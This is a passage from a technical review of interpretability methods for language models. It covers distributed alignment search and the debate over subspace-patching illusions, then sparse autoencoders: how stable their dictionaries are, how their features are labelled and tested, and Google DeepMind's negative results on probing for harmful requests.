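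The hypothesis is weaker than it looks, because IIA depends only on the algorithm's output. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, therefore drop the executable algorithm. The researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and gives a rule for how they should change, and the target comes from the network's own probabilities. They also varied the training data for one variable, the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Having a wide choice of sources mattered more than matching the pairs carefully. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered IIA by at most 1.34 points, whereas drawing the sources from a less varied pool lowered it by 5.63.

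Their results also show a problem with using the correct answers as training targets. A patch transfers whatever the model has computed, which may not be the correct answer. When they patched from science questions that the model had answered wrongly, a subspace trained on the correct answers transferred the model's own wrong answer in 72.1 per cent of cases, compared with 85.9 per cent for a subspace trained on the model's probabilities.

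### A perfect score and a wrong label

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation. For example, A, A, B, B counts as true because both pairs are equal, and A, B, C, D because both are unequal. Their algorithm computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality variables with an IIA of 100 per cent, while the best groups of individual neurons reached only 60 per cent in a brute-force search. Guessing would give 50 per cent. (These are the best of three runs, measured on training data.)

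The subspace that Geiger and colleagues found for "first pair equal" seems to hold the relation itself, separately from the objects. The alternative was that it held the two objects and a later layer compared them. To check, they learned a second rotation inside the subspace, looking for the identity of the first object. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 50 per cent.

The same check changed the interpretation of a second experiment. The language model BERT received two sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and judged whether the first sentence implied the second. DAS found a subspace of layer 9 that seemed to encode whether the first word entails the second, again with an IIA of 100 per cent. But this subspace could be split into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the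 subspace stored both words, from which the model could still work out the relation.

Swapping the whole subspace should give the same result under either label, because replacing both words also replaces their relation. The high score was accurate for the interventions used to compute it, and only a finer intervention showed that the label was wrong. This kind of mistake can happen even when the optimisation has no flaw.

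Another concern is how much freedom DAS has in choosing a subspace. Geiger and colleagues also applied it to untrained networks with random weights, which solved the equality task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large enough random network contains some direction that happens to move the output in the desired way.

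### A patch that works by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a subspace patch can succeed even when the part of the network that normally carries the variable stays untouched. Their smallest example takes a number $x$, stores the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and reads it out with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$:

$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

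The network copies its input to its output through the third coordinate. The first coordinate also varies with the input, but its read-out weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. The second is always zero on real inputs, but changing it would affect the output because its read-out weight is 2. Makelov and colleagues therefore call it dormant.

Now patch from a run with input $x'$ into a run with input $x$, along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by $(x' - x)/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, entirely because of the disconnected coordinate. Adding that difference back along $v$ changes the first two coordinates equally:

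$$(x, 0, x) \;\rightarrow\; \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right)$$

The output is then

$$2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the patch changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5, while the third coordinate stays at 1. It uses the difference in the disconnected first coordinate to change the dormant second one, which produces a state that no input could produce. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, because the read-out ignores the first and the second is 0 for both inputs.

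An MLP block has many directions that make this possible. In GPT-2 Small, the block's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space. DAS can combine an ignored direction that reflects the variable with a dormant direction that affects the output.

### The illusion in IOI and factual recall

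Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a subspace encoding the position of the repeated name at two sites in layer 8, both at the last token. The first site was the MLP block's neuron activations. Any subspace found there would be suspect, because Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little to the task. The second was the residual stream after layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 and the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10.

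They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They mainly measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. A reduction of 100 per cent makes the two logits equal on average, and a larger one makes the model prefer the repeated name. They also counted how often the model's answer switched.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
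|---|---|---|
| MLP: all neuron activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the Name Movers' query weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results match the small example. Patching along one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching all the activations, including that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Before the patch, the block's output hardly depended on the order of the names, but afterwards it depended strongly on that order.

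Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activations reduced the logit difference by 62 per cent. When Makelov and colleagues patched the ignored and the readable parts separately, so that a difference in one could no longer affect the other, the reduction fell to 17 per cent. They also repeated the search in an MLP block with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the real block, so the effect evidently didn't come from what the block had learned.

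The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Its effect remained after the part that the Name Movers' query weights do not read was removed, and 91 per cent of its length lay in the 192-dimensional space that those weights read. A random direction would have about half its length there. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without DAS, the direction in the stream that would most shift the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would give about 0.03. The S-Inhibition Heads were the only heads whose contribution along the DAS direction differed between the two name orders.

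This is strong evidence, and much of it depends on the object view. Earlier work on heads had established which components write the position and which read it, so the researchers knew where to look and which weights to compare. The result also identifies one direction that carries most of the position signal, which patching whole heads could not do.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar illusion in factual recall. They used GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS learned a direction in the MLP activations to patch so that the model would give the second fact's answer instead of the first's. The patches often worked, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the ignored part of the direction or patched the whole activation.

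This helps explain why a model-editing method called ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact being edited, as other researchers had found. ROME changes a fact by slightly altering an MLP block's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a change along one direction of the activations closely approximates a ROME edit, and that its effect depends almost entirely on the part of the change that the unedited matrix ignores. An edit can therefore activate a dormant route whether or not the layer stored the fact. This doesn't count against ROME as an editing tool, but a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores its knowledge.

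They expect the illusion to be common. Whenever one component passes a variable to another through the residual stream, any MLP block in between also receives it. The block's neuron activations will usually reflect the variable somewhere in the ignored dimensions. Since the output matrix can write in every direction of the stream, some pattern of activations will write the direction that the later component reads. DAS can produce the illusion by combining this pattern with the ignored dimensions that reflect the variable.

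### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, who include all the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may lie partly in the space those weights ignore.

To show this, they apply the test to the third coordinate of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the read-out, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with the second part alone, from 5 into 1, moves the output only to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the third coordinate even though it carries the signal.

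The figure depends on the length of the patching vector. Wu and colleagues use the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) as it stands, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a direction of length 1. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, the same patch gives exactly 5, because the vector points along the read-out weights. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the test fail by more, but in this network it removes the failure. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the true carrier does. So the test cannot identify the true carrier in this example at either scale. Wu and colleagues are still right that partial overlap with an ignored space doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

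Their objection to the IOI evidence is about how success was measured. Patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure rather than a misleading success. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it consistently halves the logit difference, even if that alone rarely switches the answer.

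Results in the reply itself support Makelov and colleagues on this narrower point. Wu and colleagues trained DAS on each head in layer 8 separately and got an IIA of 0 per cent every time. When they used all the heads except one, the IIA fell most when the missing head was 8.6 or 8.10, the two S-Inhibition Heads in that layer. Using only those two heads gave an IIA of less than 20 per cent. A low IIA at one site can therefore mean that the site holds only part of the variable.

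The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer, which is hardly a hypothesis about how the model recalls facts, and that it would probably not work for other facts. They favor training on many examples and testing on new ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DAS when it is used as its developers recommend. The criticism weakens the argument about ROME less, because ROME also changes particular facts.

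The two groups agree closely on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the IOI experiment, DAS reached an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP activations. Most of the signal appeared during layer 8, where the IIA was about 11 per cent in the stream entering the layer, 48 per cent in the output of its attention block and 69 per cent in the stream leaving it. Neither group would conclude from these numbers that the MLP block supplies the position.

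The two groups disagree about whether the architecture's components mark real boundaries. Both acknowledge that a rotation of the small network's hidden state turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues take this as an example of one network having several correct descriptions. Makelov and colleagues reply that the equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and that researchers have observed heads and MLP blocks doing different kinds of work. They also think it unlikely that the MLP block really holds two position signals that cancel out, partly because the direction also appears with random weights, and partly because nearly exact cancellation would have to occur in many blocks. The case for calling the MLP direction an illusion therefore depends partly on treating heads and MLP blocks as real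 units, as the object view does.

### Controls for a learned subspace

A common baseline is to patch a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at the same site, which shows how much of the effect comes from the act of patching. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two weaknesses in its own version of this control. A random $k$-dimensional subspace contains only about $k/5120$ of the squared length of a 5,120-dimensional activation, far less than the subspace under study. The comparison therefore can't show whether this particular subspace matters or whether any subspace the model uses heavily would have a similar effect. The study also drew only one random subspace, which gives little information about how much random subspaces vary.

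A random baseline also gives little protection against the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe. DAS selects its direction for its effect, so even the direction found in the MLP with random weights would probably have a larger effect than a random direction. A more specific test is to compare the learned direction with the weights that read it, as Makelov and colleagues did in the residual stream. They also recommend working in the residual stream because every earlier signal at that token position has to pass through it and cannot bypass the patch.

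Testing on new data catches a different problem, overfitting. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names and one template, it worked better on those sentences than on varied ones. Changing the format can reveal the limits of a subspace that does generalise. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace for the position of the correct option, using questions whose options were labelled with letters. With lowercase letters, it transferred the position every time. When the base prompt used digits, it succeeded in only 45.3 to 49.3 per cent of cases, although the model answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly. The model apparently doesn't rely on that subspace alone when the labels are digits.

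Another approach is to check whether the patched activation resembles a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. A patch that moves an activation outside its natural range isn't always harmful, but it can activate such a pathway. Measuring how far the patch moves the activation seems an obvious safeguard.

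*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested that safeguard by planting pathways in models, so it could tell which successful patches had used them. It scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. Distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task involving gender, and never exceeded 0.62 on any task. Checking for unusual activity downstream of the patch worked better, scoring between 0.82 and 1.00, provided that the pathway showed up in individual units.

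The same study found that DAS readily exploits such pathways. On the gender task, when the pathways were present during training, between 81 and 100 per cent of DAS's successes came mainly through them. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural downstream activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent. Because the pathways were planted, these figures show how vulnerable DAS is, but not how often such pathways occur naturally.

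### A subspace reported as a margin

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give an example of careful baselines in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They studied how a model keeps what is true in reality separate from what is true in a painting, a belief or a memory. They call these contexts "mental spaces", a term from linguistics. A typical prompt gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentions the cup again. They hypothesise that a subspace at this last mention selects which context the model reads the colour from.

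In Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, they patched in an activation to make the model give the painting's colour, and measured how often it did:

| Subspace patched | Gave the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| Random, 1 dimension | 58.3% |
| Difference between average activations, 1 dimension | 58.3% |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 88.3% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 96.7% |
| DAS, 4 dimensions | 100% |

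The second row would look like a moderate success without the first. The random patch already gives 58.3 per cent because almost any direction carries some information about the colour. Steele and colleagues therefore count only the margin above that baseline, which is 30 points for one DAS dimension in this run.

Steele and colleagues also show why comparing against a single random direction is unreliable. In a related experiment, they added the difference between average activations to the stream, and the model switched colours 48 per cent of the time. Three random directions gave rates from 2 to 57 per cent, so the 48 per cent could have looked impressive or worthless depending on which one was drawn. The range over 20 random directions was 16 to 58 per cent. Because 48 per cent falls within that range, they concluded that their hand-built direction had no demonstrable effect.

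Their main claim is that one mechanism serves many kinds of context. To test it, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind, such as hypothetical statements, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs. They scored the transfer between a random floor and the subspace's success on its own kind:

$$T = \frac{c - r}{w - r}$$

Here $c$ is the success rate on the other kinds, $r$ the rate for a random subspace of the same size, and $w$ the rate on the kind used for training. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was 0.7. Averaged over three training runs per model, the results were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for a Pythia model and 0.71 for a Falcon model. The lowest runs for Qwen and Falcon fell just short, at 0.67 and 0.66. Subspaces trained on statements about the past also worked on statements about the future in 81 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with a random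 baseline of 27 to 33 per cent.

Overfitting does not easily explain such transfer, since DAS never saw the other kinds of context. The transfer is weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, because one pathway could respond to patches from several kinds of context. Steele and colleagues describe the DAS subspace as staying within the natural range of activations, but the DAS loss does not enforce this.

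A further experiment shows how much a learned subspace depends on the output used to train it. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the model's reported colour did so every time, but never changed who received the object. A subspace trained to change the recipient also succeeded every time, and changed the reported colour in only 32 per cent of cases. The separation was less complete in Falcon, where the subspace for reported colour also changed the recipient 49 per cent of the time. If the researchers had trained only the first subspace, they could easily have labelled it "the object's colour" and expected it to control everything that depends on colour.

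## What does a sparse autoencoder find, and do its features belong to the model?

DAS can find a subspace only after a researcher has chosen a variable to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary without that choice, so it can find things nobody thought to look for, but researchers also have no prediction to check the result against.

SAE features capture something about how a model works, since ablating a handful of them can ruin its performance on one task. But training a second SAE on the same activations produces a substantially different dictionary. This is evidence against treating any one dictionary as a list of the model's own parts, though its features can still be used as partial descriptions of the model.

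### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results. In the standard form, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also use,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i^\top (x - b) + c_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

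ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder direction $w_i$ and the offset $c_i$ determine when feature $i$ is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vector $b$ is an offset common to all activations. Training typically minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Each $d_i$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths to match.

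The penalty also lowers the strengths of the features that remain. If an activation is exactly $2d_1$, the loss is $(2 - f_1)^2 + \lambda f_1$, which is lowest at $f_1 = 2 - \lambda/2$ rather than at 2. Newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE can penalise the number of active features instead of their strength.

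### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can still represent three features if they are rarely active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three unit directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

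Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions and all the offsets are zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference caused by the overlap between the directions, and the ReLU sets them to zero. This leaves only the first feature, at the right strength, so the decoder reconstructs (2, 0) exactly.

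| True strengths | Activation | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method fails when several features are active at once. In the second row, interference from the first feature completely hides the second. In the third row, the three directions cancel, so no decoder could distinguish the result from an activation with no active features.

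Sparsity therefore makes it possible to recover more features than a layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that, in theory, if up to $k$ features are active at a time, a single linear map can recover every combination only if the layer's width grows roughly with $k^2$. They also report that a procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation can succeed with a width that grows roughly with $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. An SAE's encoder takes one linear step and applies a ReLU, so the second result does not automatically apply to it.

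The example also assumes that we know the three directions. A real SAE has to estimate them from activations, which is harder. Shi and colleagues separate the claim that a decoder can read a feature's value accurately from the claim that the data determine which directions the network uses, because the first can be true when the second is false.

### Labelling and testing a feature

Researchers usually label features automatically. One language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "adverbs of frequency". A second model sees only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on new passages. In SAE results published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind score a label by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activation strengths.

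Averaging these scores over a dictionary can mislead. Smith and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE for GPT-2 Small in which 768 unreadable features do all the reconstruction and 30,000 others each respond to one particular pair of words. Its average score would be excellent, so they weight each score by how often the feature is active. Zhang and Wang found a milder form of the problem in real SAEs. The ten most frequently active features made up a median of 7.8 per cent of the total feature strength on an input, and over 30 per cent in some SAEs. The features that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another.

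A label describes when a feature is active, but an experimenter has to intervene on the feature to find out what it does. Ablating feature $j$ subtracts $f_j(x)\,d_j$ from the activation. Steering adds a chosen multiple of $d_j$, whether or not the feature was active, to test whether the output changes as the label suggests. In both cases the experimenter has to keep the SAE's reconstruction error from affecting the comparison, either by adding the original error back after the edit or by comparing two runs that both use the reconstruction.

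### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits like the one for IOI out of SAE features. They used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and trained SAEs on the outputs of its attention blocks, the outputs of its MLP blocks, and the residual stream. They then wrote each activation as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

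where $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because this sum is exact, the rewritten model computes the same output as before, and both the features and the error terms can be nodes in a circuit.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement. "The teacher" calls for "is" and "The teachers" for "are", so the metric $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Patching every feature separately would take far too long. Marks and colleagues instead estimate each effect from the slope of the metric:

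$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\left(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature. The estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they combined slopes from ten points between the clean and patched activations. They kept the nodes with large estimated effects and selected the connections between them in a similar way.

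To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison flatters the features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

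They also examined one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. The account is easy to follow, but they used a high threshold to keep the circuit down to 86 nodes. Its faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour lay outside it.

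The paper's practical application is a method called SHIFT. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the labels of the features the classifier relied on and ablated the ones that seemed to be about gender. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. Retraining the classifier after the ablation raised these figures to 93.1 and 89.0 per cent. Neither step required examples of male nurses or female professors. Samuel Marks has since acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it seemed.

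A transcoder is a related tool that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activation it receives. The transcoder does this with a wide layer that has few active features. Researchers can then trace features through the transcoder in place of the original block, but as Shi and colleagues note, a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

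### What the reconstruction leaves out

If a dictionary contained all the parts of an activation, the active features would add up to it. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the error in this sum was 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Even a small error can matter, because the training loss weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, not by how much later layers depend on it.

Good evaluation scores alone cannot establish that an SAE's features are the model's own. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so an SAE can evidently do well on such tests without having learned much about which directions the model uses.

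### A different seed gives a different dictionary

An SAE starts training from random weights, generated by a seed that is unrelated to the model under study. If SAEs recovered the model's own features, different seeds should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

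They paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP block in the small model Pythia-160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

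Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the strength penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries with that penalty and found that over 90 per cent of features were shared.

The unshared features are not simply noise. On average they were harder to interpret, but many had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. The first feature may well correspond to something real that the second SAE missed. So the instability doesn't refute any particular feature, but it does show that a single run can't provide a complete inventory. Paulo and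 Belrose call the result a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. (Two dictionaries with different features may still span similar subspaces, which a later section takes up.)

### Does a feature do what its label suggests?

A feature's decoder direction is fixed, so ablating it always changes the activation along the same line. The effect on the output can still vary with context, because later layers process that change differently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much it varies, using three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

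They distinguished "value-like" features, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, which are tied to an operation such as copying an earlier word, whatever the word is. To find pointer-like features, they selected those that were active on at least 90 per cent of the prompts for a task, including tasks with arbitrary words and made-up rules. Some of the resulting sets had a large effect on accuracy. In one task, the model had to learn which pairs of words went with which label. Ablating nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

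Hoang and colleagues then ablated each feature by itself in up to 64 contexts, and recorded the change in every logit as a vector $\Delta$. The average similarity between these vectors shows whether the feature has one consistent effect:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \ne b} \cos\left(\Delta_a, \Delta_b\right)$$

$C$ is close to 1 if ablation always moves the logits in the same direction. Of 239 pointer-like features (some counted for more than one task), three had effects in a consistent direction and three had effects confined to a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the patterns in the analysis. Of 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 25 had effects in a consistent direction, and about 19 per cent showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions.

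If a pointer-like feature is labelled correctly, its effect should vary with context. A feature that helps to copy a word should affect the logit of "apple" in one sentence and "car" in another. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using such a feature as a fixed steering direction than against its label. It is harder to reconcile with the labels of value-like features, since one might expect a feature for France to have much the same effect everywhere. Hoang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which steering with SAE features changed behaviour in ways that the features' labels did not predict. Their own measurements all come from one layer of one model, and they did not clearly classify most of the features.

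### Wider dictionaries and causal dimensionality

The additional features in a wider dictionary may have little influence on the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, May 2026) compared seven SAEs, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

They define the causal dimensionality of a layer as the effective number of directions in which a small change alters the output. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of slopes that relates each logit to each dimension of the activation. Average $J^\top J$ over many inputs, take its eigenvalues, and divide each by their total to get shares $p_i$. Then

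$$\kappa = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

$\kappa$ would be 2,304 if all 2,304 dimensions of the layer mattered equally, and 1 if only one mattered. Calculating it directly requires a lot of computation, so Sarkar and Deka estimated it by counting SAE features. They counted a feature as represented if it was active on more than one token in 10,000, and as causally active if its estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 2 per cent of the features in the smallest dictionary passed, then kept it fixed.

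The number of represented features rose from 15,973 to 249,566, a factor of 15.6. The number of causally active features rose from 328 to 1,427, a factor of only 4.35:

| Dictionary size | Causally active features |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The last doubling of the dictionary nearly doubled the number of causally active features, so the counts had not levelled off. Sarkar and Deka nevertheless concluded, from a curve fitted to the last four points, that the number levels off at about 1,990 (95 per cent interval 545 to 5,130). There is better evidence that the number of causally active features grows more slowly than the number of represented ones, but this too depends on choices in the analysis. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of causally active features grew by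 a factor of 21.4, faster than the represented ones, and the study failed its preregistered robustness test. An appendix reports much steadier ratios over a narrower range of thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The finding also depends on comparing dictionaries with similar numbers of active features per token. In a series without that control, the count rose from 328 to 28,801.

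The comparisons between models add little, because Sarkar and Deka set the threshold separately for each model to let 2 per cent of the dictionary through. Gemma-2-9B also has 328 causally active features at the smallest width because that is 2 per cent of 16,384. About 98 per cent of the represented features fell below the threshold in a single SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 95 per cent in one for Pythia-410M.

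A feature with little effect on general text can still be important for a particular task. Sarkar and Deka checked their scores against 56 features from the agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues. The top 5 per cent of features included 55 of the 56 when scored on agreement sentences, but scores from general text recovered only 4 per cent of the 56. Whether a feature counts as "causally active" therefore depends on the collection of text used. The number of causally active features also does not measure how many causal parts the model has, because replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised it from 328 to 3,040.

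### Can a dictionary list everything a model uses?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list every feature in a model, so that they could check for undesirable ones and conclude, for instance, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this presupposes a single objective decomposition that SAEs can find. The hope relies on a strong version of the feature view, in which everything the model computes with has its own direction, and someone can discover what each direction means by reading the text that activates it. There is good evidence that many properties of text have directions, but that is a much weaker claim.

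The IOI circuit is a reason to doubt the strong version. The meaning of the S-Inhibition Heads' position signal comes from how the Name Mover Heads use it, so someone who saw only a list of sentences on which the signal took a certain value might find no pattern in them.

Other parts of the computation may have no direction. The rule "copy the name" is in the Name Mover Heads' OV weights. The activations have to contain the name but need not represent the rule, so a complete list of active features could still leave it out. Making the dictionary larger does not help. At the extreme, an SAE with a separate entry for every activation in its training data would explain nothing, even though it could reconstruct each one perfectly.

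How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone using SHIFT to remove gender features needs the labels on those features to be roughly right, but the dictionary can omit many other things. Concluding that a model has no feature for deception requires a complete dictionary. Marks defends SAEs for the first kind of use. He describes them as a kind of clustering loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, and argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete understanding should be useful already. He accepts that anyone who was counting on a complete and accurate list has good reason to be disappointed.

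### Google DeepMind's negative results

If SAEs are justified by their usefulness, they should do something better than simpler tools. Smith and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They compared a baseline linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with a probe that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to generalise better to new datasets and new jailbreaks because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

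The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap for the original SAEs. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' failures in probing, steering and making models forget information.

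The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. An important feature for separating harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team then corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such accidental patterns about as well using simple methods without SAEs.

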